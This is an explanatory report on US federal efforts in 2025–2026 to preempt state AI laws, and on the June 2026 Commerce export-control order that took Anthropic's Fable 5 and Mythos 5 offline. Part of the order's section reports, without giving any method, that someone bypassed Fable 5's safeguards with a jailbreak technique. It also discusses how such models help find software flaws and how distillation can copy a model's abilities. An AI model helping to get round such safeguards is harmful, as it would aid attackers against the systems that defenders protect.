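In November 2025, before President Trump acted alone, Republicans tried once more to get preemption through Congress by adding a moratorium on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Legislators attach unrelated measures to that bill because Congress passes it every year. Unlike the summer's budget bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

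Much of the summer's opposition returned. A coalition of 300 state policymakers wrote to Congress in late November to oppose the plan, and 36 attorneys general did the same on 25 November, according to the letters cited in EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026). Republicans had dropped the provision by 3 December. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) called the attempt "even-less-successful" than the one the Senate had rejected by 99 to 1. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December.

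### The order and its deadlines

Trump gave three reasons for the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that fifty sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, that some states push developers to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate conduct outside their borders. The order gives tasks to four agencies and his own advisers.

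| Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January |
| Commerce Department: a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Still missing on 24 April |
| Commerce Department: conditions on leftover broadband money | 11 March | Still missing on 24 April |
| FTC: a statement on when its ban on deception overrides state law | 11 March | Proposed 1 July, not final by 29 November |
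| FCC: a proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting for the list on 24 April |
| White House advisers: a proposal for Congress | No date | Published 20 March |

The missing list mattered more than the other delays because several parts of the order depended on it. Publishing the list would not have voided any state law, but states with listed laws would have lost broadband money, the task force could have picked its targets from the list, and the FCC's 90 days would have begun. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the overdue tasks as hard for agencies, which needed novel policies that could survive in court. On 29 November Broadband Breakfast reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws and mentioned neither a published list nor an FCC proceeding.

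Commerce had to identify at least two kinds of state law. The first requires models to "alter their truthful outputs", as the administration said Colorado's law on discrimination by AI did. The second compels developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, particularly the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The requirement to identify the second kind was the greater threat to frontier safety rules, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are disclosure laws.

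That theory has some support in case law. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handle content such as hate speech. But courts are more willing to let governments require factual statements about a product, and a summary of test results looks more like a product warning than an opinion about hate speech. California would find it harder to defend the parts of SB 53 that make a company explain its own judgements about which risks are catastrophic.

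### Broadband money and the FCC

Trump's order threatened less broadband money than Senator Cruz's moratorium might have. It applied only to "non-deployment funds", the money a state has left after paying to build connections. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would be ineligible for these funds. Without a list, no state could tell whether it was ineligible, though a cautious legislator might still have hesitated to pass a new AI law.

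The legal theory is that Congress gave Commerce discretion over the remaining money. The objection is that Congress created the program to extend broadband and never mentioned AI laws. Courts also ask whether a condition relates to the grant's purpose. Trump tried to address this by ordering Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband construction. The connection is weak, since requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan has no obvious effect on whether a rural county gets fibre.

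Courts have rejected some similar conditions on other grants. A federal judge in Rhode Island permanently barred the administration from tying public safety grants to cooperation on immigration, according to Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement*. The case shows that states can win such suits, but it involved different statutes, so it does not settle the broadband question.

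Trump also asked every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. To receive a three-year research grant, for example, California might have had to promise not to fine developers under SB 53 during those three years.

The FCC's task was the most directly relevant to frontier developers. If the commission had adopted a federal reporting standard, developers might have filed one report instead of separate ones with California and New York. The main objection was that the FCC's authority over AI development was doubtful.

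The FCC had already touched on state AI laws in an inquiry into obstacles to building wired networks. State attorneys general and EPIC filed comments in December 2025, and EPIC described the inquiry as an attempt to preempt state AI policy. Even if Commerce had published its list on 11 March, the FCC would have had until 9 June to begin deciding whether to adopt a standard.

### The task force and its legal arguments

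Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memorandum of 9 January. She or her appointee would lead it, with members from the Justice Department's senior offices and its Civil Division, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. It would consult David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, about which state laws to challenge. Democratic senator Ed Markey had already introduced a bill to stop agencies from spending federal money to carry out the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

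One of the two main arguments the task force could make was that federal regulations already preempt a state law, but few federal regulations covered AI development. Trump had revoked the reporting order that came closest. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) contrasted the task force with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, where Congress itself chose to limit the states.

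The other argument was that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over that commerce, and courts have long held that this also limits the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Judges use this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly against laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders.

*Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, published by the conservative Daily Signal, pointed to a serious obstacle in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Farmers in that case argued that California's rules on how pigs are housed raised costs across the country, and the Supreme Court refused to strike down the rules on that ground alone. SB 53 also treats Californian and outside companies alike, and several of the largest developers it covers are Californian.

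A challenger can still argue that a law's burden on commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. But a state can answer that preventing mass casualties is a large benefit and that a publication duty companies mostly fulfilled before the law existed is a small burden. The challenger's argument is stronger against a law that requires a company to redesign its product.

### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was such a law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that are a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and companies using the systems would have to assess their effects every year. On 9 April 2026, less than three months before these duties were to begin, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued the state's attorney general.

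National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes several constitutional claims made by xAI. The company argued that Colorado was compelling speech, because xAI would have to retrain or constrain its Grok chatbot to reflect the state's view of fairness. It also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause, because the act applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer was.

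The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later, and the court agreed. The department claimed that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorizing discrimination. The act counted an unlawful disparate impact on a protected group as discrimination, but exempted systems used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department's claim did not depend on Trump's order or on preemption by a federal regulation.

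The court never had to decide, because on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that mostly requires companies to give notice when they use AI in important decisions. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The law still addresses discrimination. According to Moriarty, it makes existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging bias.

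The timing suggests that the lawsuits helped, since Colorado replaced the act five weeks after xAI sued. But the governor had wanted changes for two years. When he signed the original act in 2024, he told legislators of his "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). In 2025, before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the act to June 2026. Legislators also had to finish before their session ended in mid-May. xAI had sued before the department joined. The lawsuits probably strengthened the people who already wanted a narrower law.

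Minnesota's legislature went ahead with a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the ban as a restriction on speech on 27 July, five days before it took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company.

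On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban. His main reason was that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). He also saw no irreparable harm to the company and readily found that the balance of interests favoured the state, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. He did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed.

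Neither case tested a frontier safety law. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July, sixteen weeks after Trump's deadline, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement applying its ban on deceptive practices to AI. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the public had until 31 July to respond.

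The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give.
2. A company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal misleads those customers, and the difference matters to them.
3. A state law can push a company to do this, for instance by making it avoid results that disadvantage a protected group.
4. The federal ban then overrides the state law by implication, but only where the two conflict, according to the FTC (2026).

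Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC's theory covers deliberate steering but not hallucinations, which are false answers caused by the technology's limits. Companies could still block some illegal content and limit their models to prevent cyberattacks. The theory would therefore do little against a law like SB 53, since publishing a safety framework does not change a chatbot's answers.

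Even for discrimination laws, the last step is hard to defend. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software ranks women lower because it learned from an employer's past hiring. To comply with state law, the company retrains it to remove that effect. The FTC might have a case if the company advertises the rankings as unadjusted. But if the company tells customers about the adjustment, it deceives nobody and still obeys the state. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC objects to an "undisclosed distortion", so a state law would directly conflict with the FTC's ban only if it prevented disclosure.

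The adjusted ranking might also be more accurate, if the women it moves up turn out to be better at the job. The theory could also be too broad. Illinois makes employers liable for discriminatory AI outputs under its general human rights law, as Mondaq notes, and federal employment law prohibits practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a business need. If avoiding such results were deceptive in itself, the FTC's position would conflict with federal civil rights law as well as Illinois law.

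Critics of the proposal had different main objections. Moriarty thought the FTC had hardly argued for preemption and had instead set out an aggressive theory for regulating AI companies itself. EPIC objected that a policy statement cannot preempt state law and that the FTC was discouraging companies from obeying valid laws. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, written for a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) thought the government should not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

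EPIC is right that the statement could not void a law, because a policy statement announces how an agency intends to act and binds nobody else. In the 2009 brand-name drug case, the Supreme Court also refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its labelling rules preempted injury claims. But the statement could still affect companies' behaviour, because a company that adjusts its model to satisfy a state without telling customers might now face a federal investigation. The company could avoid most of that risk by disclosing the adjustment, and the state's rule would remain intact.

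Colorado's act remained the FTC's main example even though the state had replaced it. This made the preemption claim less useful, because the version of the act with the broad duty to avoid disparate impact never took effect. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

### The legislative framework of March 2026

Trump's advisers also had to write a proposal for Congress, whose power to displace state law was clearer than that of his agencies. The White House published the proposal, a four-page framework, on 20 March. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and expected Republicans to struggle to fit everything the White House wanted into a bill that could win Democratic votes.

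In the December order, Trump had told the advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on:

- the safety of children;
- computing and data centre infrastructure, except for general reforms to permits;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

The advisers could add other topics to the protected list. Under these instructions, a state could keep a rule protecting children from chatbots or decide which AI tools its police buy. Frontier model safety was not on the list, so the advisers were free to propose preempting SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

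Some of Trump's allies wanted to preserve more state law. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former members of his administration, thought a federal framework should distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". A rule requiring developers to publish their safety plans could count as one of those protections.

Matt Schruers of CCIA welcomed the framework's emphasis on American leadership but warned that rules "not calibrated for risk" could end up in court. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. They disagreed partly about what federal duties should be imposed in exchange for preemption, an issue that had also divided people over the 2025 moratorium. A "minimally burdensome" standard could mean mandatory safety tests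 or almost no duties. House members later had to settle that question in their own drafts, including the FRONTIER Act.

### Utah and the effect of pressure

The White House's influence was clearest in Utah, where it involved no lawsuit or funding cut. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, sponsored HB 286, the AI Transparency Act, which used essentially the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it.

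On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah AI bill and that the bill was "unfixable". It offered no way to keep even the bill's child safety provisions, although Trump had told his advisers to leave child safety to the states. The bill had the unanimous support of a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

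The White House's letter is stronger evidence of influence than the timing in Colorado, because it went to a leader with a large say over which bills reach the floor, whose party's members had good reason to avoid a fight with Trump. It does not prove that the White House killed HB 286, since Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. White House staff also contacted legislators in other Republican states to seek changes to AI bills, which Axios called an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" in place of a federal policy.

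Other states kept legislating despite the pressure. By EPIC's count, legislators introduced about 1,400 AI bills in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. The enacted laws are better evidence than the number of bills. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. New York finished amending the RAISE Act in March, and Illinois passed a law requiring independent audits of some large frontier developers, as *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) noted in December. The National Law Review found that state activity on AI sped up between May and August, after the administration had published its framework and joined the Colorado case.

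In June, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that state legislators had retreated from broad attempts to regulate AI, including liability for bias, and were returning with more targeted bills. Levy traced the retreat to governors who had vetoed or derailed earlier bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, before Trump's order and while Biden was still president. Texas first considered a bill much like Colorado's in December 2024, but the Texas law that took effect in January 2026 was much narrower.

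The pressure seems to have worked best on Republican legislators who had not yet passed a frontier safety law. California, New York and Illinois, which did adopt such laws, all had Democratic governors who risked little by defying Trump. The pressure may have kept these laws from spreading to Republican states in 2026, but one failed bill in Utah is not enough to establish a pattern.

The effect may not last even in Utah. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters had many reasons for their choice, but opposing the White House on AI did not prevent Fiefia from winning. In 2027 he will join the state Senate, where HB 286 died.

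## Federal review of models and the order against Anthropic, April to August 2026

President Trump's officials began checking AI developers' models while he was pressing states not to regulate the developers. This followed the April 2026 arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that the company shared the model with a limited group of companies and institutions and warned that it was too risky to distribute more widely. By early June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access through an invitation-only program called Project Glasswing.

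This skill helps attackers as well as defenders. A company that makes hospital software can use such a model to search its code for security flaws and fix them, while a criminal can run the same search to break in. The most valuable flaws are those nobody has noticed, because no fix exists yet. If defenders get the model first, they have time to repair their systems before attackers catch up.

The law firm Lewis Brisbois said the new models prompted the administration to change its approach. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have asked developers to let the government review their models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives argued that this would delay their products, and the final version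 cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

### The early-access order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design a voluntary process along these lines:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
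2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service, decides. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

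Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. Federal testers could have it from 1 September, 30 days before the first release. But 30 days is the maximum, so the developer could hand the model over on 30 September and still be following the process. If the testers found something alarming, the order would give them no power to delay either release.

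Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government, but officials received only those reports. Under Trump's order, officials can get access to the model itself if the developer agrees. Trump's order also applies to models based on their capabilities rather than the computation used to train them, so it could cover a small model built for hacking, the kind that Governor Newsom had complained SB 1047 would miss. However, it covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

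The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order left it unclear which bodies would do the technical work and how they would pay for it.

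The same analysis identified three possible gaps in a voluntary system: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that if many companies share sensitive details of their models, the federal systems that hold those details become an attractive target for hackers.

The deadline for the test and the framework was 1 August. The test is classified, so outsiders cannot see the threshold, although officials may share assessments with developers. Two days after the deadline, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration that "many questions of implementation remain". They asked what standards officials would apply, whether independent experts could take part, and which officials would evaluate models, which the order only partly specifies.

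Trump's order also states that "nothing in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models, but that limit applies only to the early-access process. Another section preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered users' questions about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a limited group of institutions that would use it to defend computer systems.

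According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped the company test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that switches off the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the government had approved the release.

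Within three days, officials had heard that someone had bypassed some of the safeguards. The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when he refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement applied at once and had no end date. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

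Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off. Its other models stayed online. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

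The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

If Anthropic is right about the other models, blocking Fable 5 alone did little to keep the capability from attackers. But even if the demonstration found only minor flaws, a skilled attacker might do more with the same technique. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter did not describe the technical problem, so outsiders had no good way to decide between the two accounts.

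Anthropic and the Defense Department had already clashed earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued over the label, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, though Sacks denied that it was connected to the earlier dispute.

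Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a letter to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list, to those organizations' foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies.

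Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. The government seems to have been concerned mainly about who would use the models. Officials could vet 100 institutions, but not the hundreds of millions of people Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to. Semafor also reported that officials had objected to one of Anthropic's earlier partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, because they considered it too closely linked to China.

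Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to cooperate with officials on protocols, standards and releases for the two models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, noted that he did not elaborate, and it remained unclear how the company had addressed the original concern. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change" and to revise the list of approved organizations at any time.

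On 30 June, eighteen days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the company still offered Mythos 5 only to selected American organizations and said it would coordinate with the government before expanding access to other partners at home and abroad. Officials thus kept some influence over who could use the stronger model after the legal restriction ended.

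### The legal basis of the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports of technology as well as goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a regulation normally needs.

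Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public rules. Those letters named specific customers who might misuse the goods, whereas the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

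One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The form of the order is easy to defend, because the statute's examples of interim controls include informing a person that a licence is required.

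The procedure is harder to defend. Before controlling an emerging technology in this way, the government is supposed to identify it through a review by several agencies, with public notice. In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His answer did not settle whether anyone had first identified the models as an emerging technology.

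The other provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared this would happen with Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the fear had some factual basis, given the models' reported ability to find unknown flaws and write code to exploit them.

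The rule lists certain countries, but the order covered every country. Commerce could answer that an item can be diverted through a third country. A Chinese agency might, for instance, use an account opened in Singapore, which a ban on Chinese users alone would miss. That is a good reason to restrict some customers outside the listed countries, but it does not explain why a British engineer working at Anthropic's own office should need a licence while an American citizen who might pass answers to a foreign government should not.

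### Is using a hosted model an export?

The biggest legal question was what Anthropic would be exporting. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. Users send prompts and receive answers over the internet, but never get a copy of the model.

The regulations treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to France, which lawyers call a deemed export. A deemed export must involve a "release" of technology or source code, so the government's case depends partly on whether answering a prompt releases the model.

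| Who uses the model | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A German engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco copies the weights to test them | The model itself | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract | An ordinary answer | Doubtful, since she never sees the weights or source code |
| A hacker abroad obtains working attack code | An answer that may itself be controlled technology | Possibly, but the letter controlled the models and not particular answers |
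| An American nurse in Ohio asks about a drug | An ordinary answer | No, but she lost access too |

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the fullest case against the government. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item does not necessarily release the technology in it, and that the mere possibility of access is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. It took the same view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

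The essay predicts that Commerce will reply that foreign users could distil the model by training another one on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. Commerce could argue that if enough answers can transfer the model's abilities, giving foreign users access to the model amounts to releasing it.

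The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code and turn it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct much of the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. If this laborious reconstruction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

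That comparison is persuasive about the text of the rules. The government has a better practical argument, because large-scale distillation can copy a model's valuable abilities without anyone stealing the weights. But this argument supports limiting customers who send millions of suspicious queries, and does little to justify treating a single question from the lawyer in Toronto as an export of the model.

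The essay also suggests that Anthropic might rely on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. This seems less convincing, because millions of people could use Fable 5 but Anthropic had never published the model itself. The exception helps the company mainly if the government is controlling access to the service, and in that case the government still has to explain why access is an export.

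Rozenshtein considered another theory, that the models' answers would be the export. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for operating a cyber weapon might fit that definition, whether they came from a person or a chatbot. But Lutnick did not identify any controlled item that the answers might relate to. He also restricted the models as a whole, including harmless answers and answers they had not yet given.

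In January 2026 the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau did not already have this power. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency arguably already has. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had stopped enforcing, had controlled the transfer of weights but not the use of a hosted model.

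On 15 June Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, although he doubted that remote use was an export. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter the next day. The legal position looked weaker in the Harvard essay, which could examine the provisions the letter cited. The government's authority seems strongest over the weights and weakest over ordinary users, who were by far the largest group the order affected.

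The government had two other possible legal bases, but neither was clearly firmer. The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, and it has used them against Russia. But Congress barred the Treasury from using those powers to restrict "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers. Commerce could also have put models with specified capabilities on its public list of controlled items. Mayer Brown suggests adding a temporary category to that list to tell every developer what worries the government. Commerce would still have had to show that using a hosted model counts as exporting it.

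A court might have resolved these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control act. That claim was a natural choice because Congress has exempted decisions under the act from most of the court review that ordinary regulations face. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

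### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its newest model, GPT-5.6. The company had shown officials what the model could do and, at their request, was releasing it first to a small group of partners. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI, as quoted by Mayer Brown, said that their "participation has been shared with the government". That wording does not make clear whether officials could reject a partner, and so control access, or were only told who the partners were.

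OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. According to Axios, the company also said that such government reviews were not sustainable.

Nobody reported that the government had cited a legal power or threatened OpenAI with a penalty, and the company could in principle have declined. But it had just watched Commerce force its main competitor's best models offline, which gave it strong reasons to agree. Kessler made the connection himself at the July hearing, when Democratic Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow Trump's June order.

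The June order creates no duty to share a model, and it disclaims licensing. But a company that refuses to share one may now expect closer attention from an agency that has shown it can act within hours. If a court ruled that using a hosted model is not an export, the threat behind this voluntary process would be much weaker.

The administration's request that OpenAI restrict access to its model is also evidence that the administration was not only punishing Anthropic. The companies were still treated unequally, because OpenAI could plan a limited release and keep its other customers on existing products, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that people were already using.

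### How a licensing statute would differ

For a few weeks, the federal government decided who could use some of the most capable American models. This resembled the licensing that senators proposed in 2023 and 2024, but a statute could have given developers protections they lacked in June.

| | Well-drafted licensing statute | Trump's early-access order | Order against Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
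|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Published criteria, perhaps with secret details | Classified cyber test | No published test | No published test |
| Notice | Developers know the rule before training or release | Developers can ask whether a model is covered | Took effect at once, three days after release | Before the wider release |
| Chance to object | Agency review, then a court | Can decline to take part | Licence application, private talks or a lawsuit | Could refuse, at some risk |
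| Who is covered | Every developer whose model meets the criteria | Developers that volunteer | One company's two models | One company's model |

A statute could make public which capabilities matter, who decides and what happens after a bad result, while keeping the questions in a test of hacking ability secret. Companies could then prepare, and courts could check whether officials had followed the rules. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable because publishing the complete test might help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it.

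Treating models equally requires some common way to measure them. The House members asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. Those are the right questions to ask about Anthropic's claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. If the claim was true, a consistent regulator would have restricted both models or neither. Kessler said the government made its own assessments and named CAISI as the body responsible, but no comparison was published alongside the order.

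Requiring a licence before release would probably not have prevented the crisis. By Anthropic's account, government testers had already examined Fable 5, and the new technique became known only after the model was public. A licensing authority that had approved the model on 9 June would have faced the same decision three days later. It would therefore have needed the power to suspend models after release as well as to approve them beforehand.

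Speed is the best argument for the government's method. If the flaw had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting weeks for public comment would have been absurd. But a statute can allow an emergency suspension and then require officials to show their evidence within a few days. It can also offer remedies short of removing the whole model, such as letting ordinary users keep it while the developer blocks cybersecurity requests more strictly. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticized the lack of a standard evaluation process and of proportionate remedies.

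Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued for such a power where outside assessments showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism, and the company later put its position into a draft bill. But in June it complained that the government had acted without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

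The five senators made similar demands in August. They asked the administration to say when it would restrict a model, how a company could respond to the evidence, and how long decisions would take. They also wanted officials to distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer could fix, and a capability too dangerous to allow. And they asked what authority the government had to informally request changes to a model, especially if it mentioned export controls as the alternative.

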